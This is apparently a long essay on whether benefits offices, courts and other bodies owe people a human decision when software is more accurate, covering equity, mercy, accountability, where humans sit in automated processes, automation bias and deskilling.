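All of these studies score people against recorded outcomes, such as a missed court date or an urgent procedure. A defender of the capacity argument can reply that such records leave out what people notice. If the caseworker sees that the mother at the hospital shouldn't lose her money, and the mother then misses her appointment as predicted, the program will be scored as right because what the caseworker saw isn't in the records. Hospitals' health-spending scores would also have passed a test that used only spending.

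This reply sometimes fails because the law limits what a decision-maker may consider. Angelova and colleagues chose bail partly because the judges they studied may consider only the risk of misconduct. If a judge jails a man for refusing to admit his guilt, that doesn't count as deeper insight, because she has no right to consider his refusal. They also reran their analysis with different kinds of misconduct, in case the judges cared more about violence than about missed court dates, and got similar results. But they say the method would be hard to apply to sentencing, where judges may pursue several aims. Decisions about benefits are more like sentencing, since an office may want to fill its appointments, protect children and treat claimants alike.

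Recent experiments with language models and the law show that whether people or tools do better can depend heavily on the measure. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o an invented war-crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. Some versions made the defendant more sympathetic, and some had a precedent in his favour. The judges were swayed by sympathy and hardly at all by precedent. GPT-4o did the reverse. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran report that GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in a different case every time, while federal judges had done so 52% of the time.

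The judges failed to see what mattered if the measure is following the law, but they may have seen something the models missed if justice sometimes requires going beyond it. Neither the experiments nor a better model can settle which reading is right. Defenders of human judgement can't simply assume the second, because sympathy for a defendant may come from his remorse or from his looks, and the results don't distinguish judges who depart from the law for a good reason from those who do so without one.

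The reply is sound but incomplete. A person who claims to perceive what the records omit should be able to say what it is, at least afterwards, and let others check. The office could ask caseworkers to write down why they overrode the program, then give those notes to claimants' advisers with the caseworkers' names removed. It could also ring families three months later and ask how they were managing. If the people whom caseworkers spared were in no more trouble than the people they sanctioned, that would count against the caseworkers' claim, whatever happened to attendance.

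Even with a perfect measure, people would see outcomes for only some decisions. If Angelova and colleagues had ignored the differences between judges and allowed for every way the jailed defendants might have behaved if released, they could have said only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the program. They got a usable answer only because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and because some judges released nearly everyone with a low score, which showed how such people behave when free.

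A benefits office has the same gap. If it stops a claimant's payments and she stops coming, nobody learns whether a phone call would have brought her back. The office can find out by assigning files to caseworkers at random, so that differences in results reflect the caseworkers rather than their claimants. It can also phone a random sample of the people it would otherwise have sanctioned, instead of sanctioning them. It should not sanction any extra people for the experiment, because nobody should lose their income to improve the office's statistics.

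## Is a human decision owed to the person it concerns, even if the tool is more accurate?

Suppose the benefits office runs those trials with a program that now reads claimants' letters, writes to ask about missing facts, and judges whether someone had a good reason for missing an appointment. A panel looks closely at a sample of cases and finds that the program got 2 in 100 wrong and the caseworkers 5 in 100. The mother at the hospital would keep her money whether the program or a caseworker decided her case, but some people would still say that the office owes her, and everyone else, a human decision.

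Anyone who thinks a human decision is owed even when the tool is more accurate needs an argument that doesn't depend on the tool making mistakes. Many of the best-known stories about automated decisions do depend on mistakes. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq 2020) retells one about Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only when "one conscientious human being" looked into it. Taylor had good grounds for complaint, but a more accurate check would have removed them.

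In paragraphs 102 and 103 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV objects to judgement by systems that lack compassion, mercy and any hope that people can change, and he warns that nobody may be left to answer for the judgement. Accuracy wouldn't resolve these objections, because a program could be right about every claimant and still be open to them.

### Equity and mercy

The mother at the hospital needs equity rather than mercy, though people often call it mercy when an official softens a rule. Aristotle explains equity in Book V, chapter 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Lawmakers have to write in general terms, so they write for the usual case, knowing there will be exceptions. Aristotle doesn't blame them, because human affairs are too varied for any general wording to fit them all. When an exception turns up, the judge should decide as the lawmaker would have if he had been there. Aristotle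 compares this to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the shape of the stone.

Whoever wrote the rule about missed appointments presumably wanted to stop people from ignoring the office, and would have excused a parent who was at a child's bedside. Excusing the mother is therefore a matter of justice, and she and any other parent in her position can demand it.

If equity means finding the answer that the lawmaker would have given, a program could be better at it than a caseworker, provided it receives the facts that make a case exceptional. *A quality of mercy is not trained* (2025), a study of AI for healthcare processes, found that early choices about how to represent cases had excluded ethical considerations from the system's design. But in the example the program has the facts it needs and uses them well, so equity is no reason for the office to prefer a caseworker.

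In a lecture summarised in UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the law professor Kiel Brennan-Marquez says he expects mercy to be much harder to automate than justice. His reason is that justice concerns what people deserve, while mercy is by definition undeserved and legal rules can't fully explain it.

Suppose a nineteen-year-old missed three appointments because he was sleeping off nights out. He has no excuse, and the penalty is a week's money. If the caseworker lets him off because she thinks the penalty is too harsh for oversleeping, she is trying to be just. If she thinks the penalty is fair but lets him off anyway to give him another chance, she is being merciful, and he would have no grounds for complaint if she had applied it.

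The philosopher Jeffrie Murphy raised a difficulty with such mercy in *Forgiveness and Mercy* (1988), written with Jean Hampton. If the caseworker has a good reason to spare the young man, that reason should already have counted in deciding what is just, and if she has none, she is being arbitrary. One answer is that a reason can make an act sensible without making it compulsory, as when someone gives to one good charity rather than another. But that freedom suits a person who is giving away something of her own. Murphy thought mercy best suited people like the creditor who forgives a debt, and he was much more doubtful about judges who show it on behalf of the state.

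Leo's remark about hope suggests what the caseworker's reason might be. The program will predict from the young man's record that he will oversleep again. The caseworker may expect this too and still give him a chance, partly because people sometimes live up to trust. The office could measure that effect by suspending some penalties at random and seeing who came back, and could then adjust the program to allow for it. But the caseworker might also be willing to give him a chance when the odds are poor, and the office can't determine by measurement how poor the odds must be before it should refuse.

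Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, claim that nobody could automate mercy, even in principle. The managers could tell the program to cancel every claimant's first penalty, and the young man would then keep his money. But he would be entitled to it under the office's rules, so cancelling the penalty would no longer be mercy. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez seem to be right about what the word means, though it's less clear that the young man has lost anything he should care about.

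### A judge who could stand trial

On the view Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) defend in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, he might have lost judgement by an equal. They first set aside the argument that people catch disastrous errors that machines miss, which they find plausible today but think "will wear thin as technology evolves".

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's own argument is about democracy. They say that people who make decisions about others should be open to having such decisions made about them, so that the two could change places, which they call role-reversibility. A juror can look at the defendant and think "there but for the grace of God go I", because the juror could one day be on trial in front of the defendant. They think role-reversibility explains some of the jury's core features and is among the best reasons to keep it, though they don't claim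 it is why juries came into existence. A program can't go to prison or lose its income, so it doesn't meet this requirement however good its verdicts are, and they say the law will be ready for robot jurors only when robots can be put on trial too.

The test depends on how likely it must be that the decision-maker and the claimant could change places. A caseworker might lose her job and have to claim benefits, but a wealthy judge will almost certainly never need them. If a bare possibility is enough, every human official passes, and the test does little to make officials think about the claimant's position. If the test requires a real risk, many judges fail it.

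People who have been in the other person's place aren't always kinder. In 2015 the psychologists Rachel Ruttan, Mary-Hunter McDonnell and Loran Nordgren asked people about a man who couldn't find work and ended up selling drugs. Those who had got through a period of unemployment felt less compassion for him than those who were currently unemployed or never had been. A caseworker who once lived on benefits and never missed an appointment may likewise have less compassion for the nineteen-year-old than a caseworker who has never needed benefits.

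Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can reply that they never promised kinder decisions, since they mean role-reversibility to matter even if machines produce better results in every way. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, doubts that it can stand as a reason on its own. He argues that we value role-reversibility because it serves other ends, which AI judges might serve in some other way. For example, we may want judges to be vulnerable to their own decisions so that they don't impose on others what they would never accept themselves. A program has no privileges to protect, so it may not need this restraint. On this view, role-reversibility might be necessary only while judges are human.

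The managers who adopt the program need restraining, but they can meet the test themselves. If they might one day have to claim benefits, and the program would treat them as it treats everyone else, they are living under their own rule. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson want whoever judges the individual case to be vulnerable in the same way, and it is harder to show that democracy requires this.

### Huq's doubts about a right to a human decision

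Many governments have AI guidelines that endorse something like a right to a human decision. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among them. In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Huq, a law professor at Chicago, looked for a general justification for such a right and didn't find one.

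Some people defend the right to a human decision on grounds of dignity. Huq replies that a human official can be worse for someone's dignity than a machine. In an overloaded welfare system, a powerful stranger goes through your failings in a few minutes and may take a dislike to you. A claimant might well prefer typing "my son is in hospital" into a form to saying it across a counter. Huq also suspects that the wish for a human to decide could be a product of our time, and that our children may find automated decisions normal.

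Another defence of human decisions is that the state should give reasons for what it does. Huq points out that it often doesn't, as when an appeal court declines to hear a case. He adds that an automated decision does have reasons, which people supplied when they chose what to predict and which data to use. That answers the objection that such decisions lack reasons, but a claimant who asks "why me?" wants to know why her own case was decided as it was, as well as why the program was designed that way.

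She may feel that the office judged her as one of a type. Huq examines this complaint by adapting an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue right now because it usually is. A friend walks past and sees that it's blue. Both have good grounds for their belief, but only the friend's belief depends on the screen's colour at that moment. If the screen turns out not to have been blue, the owner was merely unlucky, but the friend should have her eyes checked.

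An office that penalises the mother because most people with her attendance record are at fault is in the owner's position, because it would penalise her whether or not she was at fault. Huq accepts that statistical evidence is suitable for predictions but not for blame, but he is mainly concerned with deterrence, since people have less reason to behave well if penalties depend on statistics. He therefore thinks that the state has a stronger complaint than the individual. That conclusion seems hasty, because the mother would be taking the blame for what other people did. Still, her complaint is about evidence. A program could examine the facts of her particular case, and a caseworker might judge her by the type of person she seems to be, as Huq also notes.

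Huq argues briefly that because mercy is discretionary, nobody is entitled to it, so the hope for it is "a poor foundation" for a right. But someone with no right to mercy may still have a right to ask for it. In *Ohio Adult Parole Authority v. Woodard* (1998), a case about a condemned man's plea for clemency, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor of the US Supreme Court wrote that judges might have to intervene if an official decided such pleas by flipping a coin, or if a state arbitrarily denied a prisoner access to the process. A defender of mercy could say that automating the decision also denies access, because the claimant has nobody to ask. This argument will persuade only people who already accept that a program can't be merciful.

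Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a human one, with protections for due process, privacy and equality. But near the start of *A Right to a Human Decision* he says that machines should not be used for ethical or otherwise morally charged judgements. He counts welfare decisions among those machines could feasibly make, and he is surely thinking of questions like whether a claimant's income is below the limit. Whether a nineteen-year-old who overslept deserves another chance looks morally charged, so on that question he may be closer to his opponents than his title suggests.

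### Federal judges, students and GPT-4o

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) compares GPT-4o's decisions in a war-crimes appeal with those of federal judges and law students who had decided the same case. The experiment gives some idea of what happens when a decision-maker can't be emotionally moved.

| | Influenced by precedent | Influenced by sympathy |
|---|---|---|
| Federal judges | Hardly | Yes |
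| Law students | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o | Yes | No |

Posner and Saran tried to prompt GPT-4o into behaving more like the judges, but none of their prompts worked. They call the model a formalist judge, one who follows the law as written. Their later results with GPT-5 suggest that newer models are no less strict.

A defender of legal consistency would say that GPT-4o did what a judge should do, because precedent lets people know in advance how courts will treat them, and two men who did the same thing should get the same result even if one is easier to like. A defender of mercy would see the defect that Leo describes, since nothing about the defendant as a person could change the model's decision. Both describe the model's behaviour correctly, but they disagree about whether a defendant's character should count once the law has settled what he did.

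The judges' behaviour gives both sides weaker support than they might like. The experiment compared only two portraits of the defendant, so we can't tell whether the judges were lenient towards the more sympathetic man or harsh towards the other, and harshness would not be mercy. Their behaviour wasn't equity either, unless they thought the lawmakers would have wanted an exception for likeable defendants.

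On these two points the students behaved like GPT-4o, which is a problem for anyone who treats this as a contest between people and machines. Aristotle might say that the students hadn't lived long enough to have practical wisdom. A cynic might say that they apply the law because they are used to getting marks for it, while federal judges have life tenure and can do what they like. In either case, being human wasn't enough to make someone responsive to the defendant. An office that wants mercy would have to hire people who are inclined to show it and allow them to.

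### What people say they want

People may prefer a human decision without being owed one. For *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 777 people in the United States between April and August 2025. Each participant considered one of four decisions (a health insurance premium, a job application, a prison sentence or a mortgage rate) and rated how acceptable it would be for a human or an automated system to make it. In three of the four cases, participants significantly preferred a human. They valued human judgement, an understanding of context and the ability to consider factors that can't be quantified, but they worried about bias in both people and machines.

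Participants also tended to see unfair results as a kind of inaccuracy. They may therefore prefer human decisions partly because they believe people get more decisions right, and evidence that the program gets more right could change that belief.

*Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge, reports a similar finding from earlier experiments in medicine. The researchers offered students a free stress assessment. When told that a doctor would do it, 40% signed up, compared with 26% when told that a computer would, although the researchers described the two as equally accurate. They traced the reluctance to a fear that a machine would ignore what was unique about the patient, which they called uniqueness neglect. People who saw themselves as more unusual were more reluctant. The reluctance went away when the researchers described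 the machine's care as tailored to each patient. So these people mostly wanted their peculiarities taken into account, and would accept a machine that did this.

People can also want a human decision that is bad for them. Huq mentions that in 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes after the community pressed for a return to human decisions. People turned out to be far worse at finding the pipes. Flint's residents had good reason to distrust the authorities, who had exposed them to lead in their drinking water, but the city's most important duty to them was to find the pipes.

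If an office can easily provide a human decision without harming anyone else, a person's preference for one is still a reason to offer it to those who ask, just as the office might offer evening appointments. To show that the office has a duty to offer it, someone would have to identify an interest that the preference protects and that the office couldn't protect another way. Otherwise the duty would depend only on the preference, and would disappear once people got used to machines.

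### Discretion lets prejudice in

The most serious objection to a duty to provide human judgement is that officials who are free to be merciful are also free to be unfair. Pardons are the purest kind of official mercy, because hardly any rules apply to them. In 2011 the news organisation ProPublica examined President George W. Bush's pardon decisions and found that white applicants were nearly four times as likely to succeed as minority applicants. The Nation (2026) describes American justice as deeply unequal for Black people, women and the poor, and adds that promoters of AI now offer the technology as the remedy.

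In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) criticise the argument that human decisions are so flawed that machines must be an improvement. They say that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. That may be true, but prejudice also does the most damage in these considerations, because it's hard to check whether an official weighed them honestly.

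A better defence is to let officials reduce a penalty but never increase one. Suppose 200 claimants have earned a penalty, half of them well-spoken and half not. The program would penalise all 200. A caseworker lets off 30 of the well-spoken claimants and 10 of the others, so 160 people lose money and nobody is worse off than under the program. Yet the 90 less well-spoken claimants she penalised can fairly complain that mercy goes mostly to people who talk like the caseworker, even though penalising the people she spared would not help them. The office could respond by checking whom its caseworkers spare and pressing them to be equally generous to everyone, but the more this succeeds, the more their mercy will resemble a rule.

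Mercy would be open to objection even if caseworkers gave it out evenly, because someone who depends on another person's mercy is still in that person's power while the mercy lasts. In *On Clemency*, written for the young emperor Nero, the Roman philosopher Seneca describes clemency as a superior's leniency towards an inferior in deciding a punishment. Nero later ordered Seneca to kill himself. Sparks and Jayaram (2021) argue that replacing officials' discretion with an automated process, which they call "rule by automation", can make people freer and more equal because nobody has to please the official. This is a strong point in a benefits office, where claimants may feel that they have to be charming to get what the law already gives them.

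It applies much less to equity, because an official who makes an equitable exception can say why, and the next person can then rely on the same reason. Offices can therefore keep most of what people value in discretion by letting caseworkers depart from the rule if they write down a reason that would hold for anyone in the same position. The nineteen-year-old will sometimes lose out, because "he seemed like a nice lad" is not such a reason.

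### Sympathy, a hearing or someone who answers

People who say that the office owes claimants a human decision may want the claimant to get sympathy, a hearing or somebody who answers for the result. Sympathy is the hardest to defend as a duty. In 1976 the philosopher Michael Stocker imagined being in hospital and learning that a friend had visited purely out of duty. The patient is reasonably disappointed, because friends are supposed to care. But a caseworker isn't the mother's friend. If the caseworker excuses her promptly and politely but feels nothing, it's hard to say how the mother has been wronged. Felt sympathy in an office is therefore valuable mostly if it helps caseworkers notice things, and in this example the program detects more.

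A hearing is easier to defend. When the office is about to take away someone's income, she should be able to give her side to whoever decides, while it can still change the result. A program that revises its decision in light of her answer may give her such a hearing, while a caseworker who has already decided does not. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, reports two experiments in which people rated proceedings before a human judge as fairer than those before an AI judge. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing or when its decision was easier to understand. Some claimants will still feel unheard unless a person has listened. Huq calls this little more than an aesthetic preference. That seems harsh about someone who is losing her income, but he is right that it's difficult to base a legal right on it.

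The best reason to involve a person is that someone must answer for the decision, which software can't do at all. Whoever answers for a decision must be able to find out why it went as it did, defend it or admit that it was wrong, and put it right. They must also have something to lose if they do this badly. A language model can generate an explanation and even an apology, but it can't resign, pay compensation or lose anyone's respect.

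A human signature on an AI-drafted ruling isn't enough to make it a human decision. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to have generative AI draft rulings on disputed unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and evidence. A human referee would review each draft, in the hope of cutting the time for a ruling "from three hours to five minutes". The referee would sign drafts she agreed with and revise those she didn't, but only revisions would prompt the department to investigate. Nobody can read a hearing transcript carefully in five minutes, so the referee who signed a ruling might have little idea why the claimant lost.

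*How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones*, from the University of Chicago Law School, mentions a federal appellate judge who asked an AI model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, and told his readers he had asked. Anyone who thinks he shouldn't have asked knows whom to criticise, and he can defend the decision because he worked through the case himself.

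The person who answers for a decision needn't have made it, though. Government ministers answer for thousands of decisions they never see. The benefits office could let the program decide and make a named official answerable for the results, as long as she had the time and power to reopen cases. Claimants would also have to be able to reach her. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme known as Robodebt to demand money back from hundreds of thousands of people who had received benefits. The scheme relied largely on averaging their yearly income, which often produced false debts. In 2023 a royal commission called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Ministers were in charge throughout, but people who disputed their debts struggled to find anyone who would take responsibility.

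Robodebt was both inaccurate and unaccountable, but even an accurate program would leave some of the same work for people to do. If it made 1,000 decisions a month and got 2 in 100 wrong, 20 people would need someone to correct the mistake. Others would lose money because of correct decisions and still want to know why. If the nineteen-year-old were one of them, the official could explain the decision to him and, if her office allowed it, cancel the penalty.

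## Where in the process should people be placed?

An office that wants to keep people in the process has to decide which parts of it to give them. One method is to list what people do better and what machines do better, and to divide the work accordingly. The best-known list of this kind comes from a 1951 report on air traffic control that the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint its eleven statements, which come to roughly this:

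| People are better at | Machines are better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint sights and sounds | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Doing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
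| Reasoning inductively | Doing many things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

A designer who followed this list would have the program calculate the claimant's score and a caseworker judge what to do about it. But several entries are out of date. Databases store and recall far more than any person can, and machine learning is a kind of inductive reasoning, since it draws general patterns from examples. Fitts and his colleagues had warned that they couldn't foresee what engineers would build.

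In 1962 Fitts pointed out a paradox. If psychologists knew exactly how people do something, engineers should be able to build a machine that does it too, so human superiority at a task mainly shows that nobody yet understands how people do it. De Winter and Dodou answer that the 1951 report credited people with abilities that nobody can describe in mechanical terms. But their example is the report's claim that no machine could reason inductively, so their answer is weaker today than it would have been in 1951.

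Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"), object to dividing up tasks in this way, even if every entry were true. Such a division assumes that a machine can take over one task and leave the rest of the job unchanged. Critics call this assumption the substitution myth, as *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (2025) explains in a discussion of AI design tools. Dekker and Woods argue that automation forces people to adapt their skills and routines.

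In the benefits office, for example, a caseworker who used to read a file to find out what was going on in someone's life now reads it to check whether the figure of 85 is right. She looks at the dates of the missed appointments and skips the recent change of address, which might once have made her wonder whether something had happened at home.

Dekker and Woods would rather ask how to make people and automation get along. De Winter and Dodou reply that such advice is useful background but doesn't tell a designer whether to automate a given task. Their complaint is fair, because somebody still has to decide whether a person or a program will phone claimants. An office can take both sides' advice by asking, for each position, what a person there could still find out and change after the software has done its part.

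### Four places for a person

The abilities in the capacity argument are useful at different points in the process, and each requires something from the office.

| Position | Abilities a person could use there | What she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Setting aims and error costs before the program runs | Seeing what a sanction really is, and judging how bad each error would be | Authority to change the target, and reports of what sanctions did to families |
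| Meeting the claimant and gathering facts | Noticing distress, and caring enough to ask what is missing | Time for a conversation, and somewhere to record the answer |
| Handling exceptions | Seeing which fact should decide this case | The original documents, and power to depart from the rule |
| Deciding appeals | Listening, reconsidering, and showing mercy where the rules allow it | Contact with the claimant, and power to reverse the decision |

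A manager who sets the aims can apply her understanding of what a sanction is to all claimants at once. But a mistake at this stage affects all of them, and the people who handle files later cannot easily correct it.

The caseworker who phones claimants has the best chance of learning something that isn't in the file. She can also most easily ask a question when she senses something in a claimant's voice. She can be useful without making the final decision, because she can record that a claimant's child is in hospital and leave the rest to a rule.

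A person who can see what matters can handle an exceptional case only if the file reaches them. If the program selects which files to pass on, it will pass on those it flags as unusual, and a file that doesn't mention the hospital looks ordinary. The office therefore needs another route, such as a telephone number on every letter that claimants can call to ask for a person.

Appeals solve part of this problem, because the claimant can point out what the program missed. But the man who wrote only "family reasons" may never appeal. If the office stops payments before hearing the appeal, even a successful appeal may come after the rent is due. Appeals protect claimants much better if payments continue until someone has decided the case.

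Many discussions of human oversight are about a person in none of these positions. Suppose an official's screen shows only a claimant's reference number, the score of 85, the word "review" and two buttons, "approve" and "reject". He may know what a punishment is, but he can't change the penalty or the aim of the scheme. He can't hear the claimant's voice or notice the hospital letter. If he feels sorry for people with high scores, he will feel equally sorry for the mother and for someone who spent the day at the races.

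An official who sees only the scores could reject every review below 90, but the program could apply that rule for him. He could reject some at random, which would spare a few families without favouring those who deserve it. Even if he had Aristotle's practical wisdom, he would do no better than anyone else, because he couldn't distinguish between two claimants with the same score. A good official would go and find the file instead of deciding from the score alone.

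### Gates and switches

The official with the two buttons is in the loop, since no letter goes out until he approves it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) calls his kind of involvement constitutive and compares him to a gate. It calls the involvement of someone on the loop corrective and compares that person to a switch.

An older scale of automation ranks arrangements by how much authority the machine has. At level 5 the computer acts only if a person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless she vetoes the action within a limited time. Baum and Laux point out that, although these levels are adjacent on the scale, moving from one to the other changes the person's role from authorising an action to stopping it.

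Corrective involvement can also happen at different times. A caseworker may be able to stop a letter before it goes out. An auditor may read last month's letters and change the program's settings. Managers may set limits in advance, such as a rule that the program can never propose a sanction below a probability of 0.9, and revise them when they see the results. Only the caseworker can save a particular claimant from a particular letter. This depends on being able to act before the decision takes effect, so the auditor could do it too if the office held all its letters until he had read them.

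Baum and Laux argue that oversight is inherently corrective. An official who has to approve every letter is part of the process and can do this without thinking. Someone the process can run without, but who is prepared and equipped to watch it and step in, may protect claimants better. They allow one person to do both jobs, but warn that this creates conflicts, since the official would be checking a process she helps to run. If an office has nobody else, they suggest that someone at another level should review the overall pattern of decisions, and that the system should show where the official's judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

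An office can misuse even these clear definitions because, as Baum and Laux acknowledge, whether somebody is a gate depends on where the process begins and ends. The official is a gate for the letter but contributes nothing to the score. If the managers count only the last click as "the decision", they can truthfully tell a claimant that a human made it.

Baum and Laux also ask whether the person could have reached the same judgement without the machine. A judge who reads a risk score alongside the rest of the case can still form her own view. By contrast, they imagine an intensive care doctor who has worked with an early-warning system for so long that she has learned to recognise danger by the signs it uses, and does so even when she overrides an alarm. Similarly, a caseworker who has read attendance scores for five years may have come to see claimants mainly as people who do or don't turn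 up. She might be very confident in her own ability to judge a case, although the program did much to shape it.

### When software has already read the evidence

Suppose the office upgrades the official's screen so that a language model summarises the claimant's fourteen pages of letters and forms: "Three absences. Claimant refers to family circumstances. No medical evidence about claimant." The summary is accurate, but it omits the medical evidence about her child. The official reads the summary carefully and approves the review.

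In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) argues that an approval like this is empty in military targeting. She discusses AI agents that use a language model to combine reports from drones, cameras, intercepted messages and patrols. In one example, a commander tells the agent that a hostage may be on one of several trucks and orders it to work out which. The agent chooses which sensors to use and how much weight to give each, finds that three cameras picked up a little blue matching the hostage's clothes, and reports a probable answer. Davidovic says it is unclear how far armies have got with such systems, but she gives several reasons to expect them.

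The agent in this example takes the initiative, interprets the evidence and breaks the commander's goal into smaller ones. It also remembers earlier events, which may change how it interprets new ones. Davidovic argues that the features that make the agent useful also take judgement away from the people around it. A human officer may still approve the strike, but he bases his approval on the agent's account of the situation.

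Her minimum standard is that human judgement should form part of an ordinary explanation of why something happened. It isn't enough that it couldn't have happened without a person. She compares the officer to a prosecutor who receives police evidence that the accused owned the right type of gun and that someone resembling him was near the scene. The police leave out a video that gives him an alibi. The prosecutor signs the papers charging an innocent man, but anyone who wants to know why he was charged will look mainly at what the police left out.

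This is a good argument against treating a signature as a safeguard, but the example depends on what the prosecutor could have done. If she could easily have asked whether the man had an alibi, her failure to ask is also part of the explanation. An approval therefore means more when the person giving it has the time and ability to go back to the evidence. Davidovic thinks nobody could check such agents in real time during a battle without another AI system that does its own interpreting. The benefits official is in a better position, because he can read the fourteen pages in perhaps twenty minutes, without the pressure of a battle.

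A human clerk could also have written the misleading summary. Davidovic can reply that the clerk's judgement would then have explained the outcome, and that somebody could hold him responsible for it. That matters, but it doesn't help the mother, who loses her money either way. It would help her if an official saw the name of the children's ward for himself.

Davidovic considers a ban on such agents unrealistic. She recommends better testing, safeguards that don't rely on a language model to interpret them, and limits on how far human judgement may be from the outcome. She also wants governments to stop relying on human involvement where it can have no effect, because it distracts from measures that might work. For the benefits office, a sensible safeguard would be ordinary code that attaches every original page to any proposal to stop someone's payments. The official might still not read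 them, but the model's output would no longer limit what he could see.

### Watching a machine that is usually right

Even a person with the right documents and a working veto may not use them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained much of this difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discussed industrial plants where automatic controls had taken over work that operators used to do by hand. Designers often saw these operators as unreliable and tried to eliminate them, but still left people the tasks that the designers couldn't think how to automate. These could be an arbitrary collection of tasks, with little support for any of them.

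One of these tasks was to check that the automatic system was working, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The company had installed the system because it did the job better than the operator, who then had to judge whether it was doing the job well. If a computer uses more information than he can follow and works faster, he can't check its decisions as it makes them. He can only judge whether the results look acceptable, but the company had already concluded that his judgement wasn't good enough.

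People also find it very hard to keep watching when almost nothing happens. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour. Managers sometimes tried to keep operators alert by making them write down the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. De Winter and Dodou point out that the 1951 report containing the Fitts list had already urged caution about expecting people to monitor complex machines and take over when the machines failed.

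Most decisions in a benefits office can wait, which is a great advantage over a chemical plant or an aeroplane. Bainbridge recommends shutting a process down automatically when something goes wrong, if this is simple and cheap. The equivalent in a benefits office is to keep paying the claimant while somebody makes a phone call. An official with a week to look into one proposed sanction has time that Bainbridge's operator lacks, but an official who has to approve 200 sanctions in a morning is in nearly the same position as the operator.

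Automation bias also affects people who are paying attention. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans, and gave them suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right (%) | Correct when the suggestion was wrong (%) |
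|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists had the evidence in front of them and had been trained to recognize the findings that the suggestion got wrong, so a missing document doesn't explain their errors.

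A 2025 trial found a smaller effect with a language model. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases along with a model's advice. The doctors who received wrong advice in three of the cases scored 73% on average, and those who received only correct advice scored 85%. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI that covered the need to check its output, so such training apparently isn't enough to protect people from wrong advice.

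It may help to have people form their own judgement before they see an AI system's suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made people think before they could rely on a suggestion, for example by making their own decision first. These designs reduced people's reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but people tended to like them less. In the benefits office, the caseworker could read the letters and write down what she would do before the program showed her the score. This would take longer and she would probably complain, but the office would learn her own view of the case.

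### Losing the skill

The capacity argument depends on the person standing by still having the ability when it is needed, which Bainbridge also doubted. Skills get worse without use, and people learn how a process behaves only by acting on it and seeing what happens. An operator who has spent years watching an automatic system may be as clumsy as a beginner when he takes over, and he is likely to take over just when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills.

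Recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for growths that may turn into cancer. An AI tool can mark suspicious areas on the screen during the examination. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced one. They looked only at examinations that doctors did without the tool, in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after.

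| | Examinations without AI | Examinations that found a growth | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4 |
| After it arrived | 648 | 145 | 22.4 |

The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they weren't beginners. If the tool caused the fall, using it for some patients over a few months made experienced doctors noticeably worse at examining the others without it.

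But the study wasn't an experiment, and something else may have changed at the same time. Including examinations with AI, the clinics did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have found fewer growths because they were busier. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't account for. The result is a good reason to look for the same effect elsewhere, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is or whether it would last.

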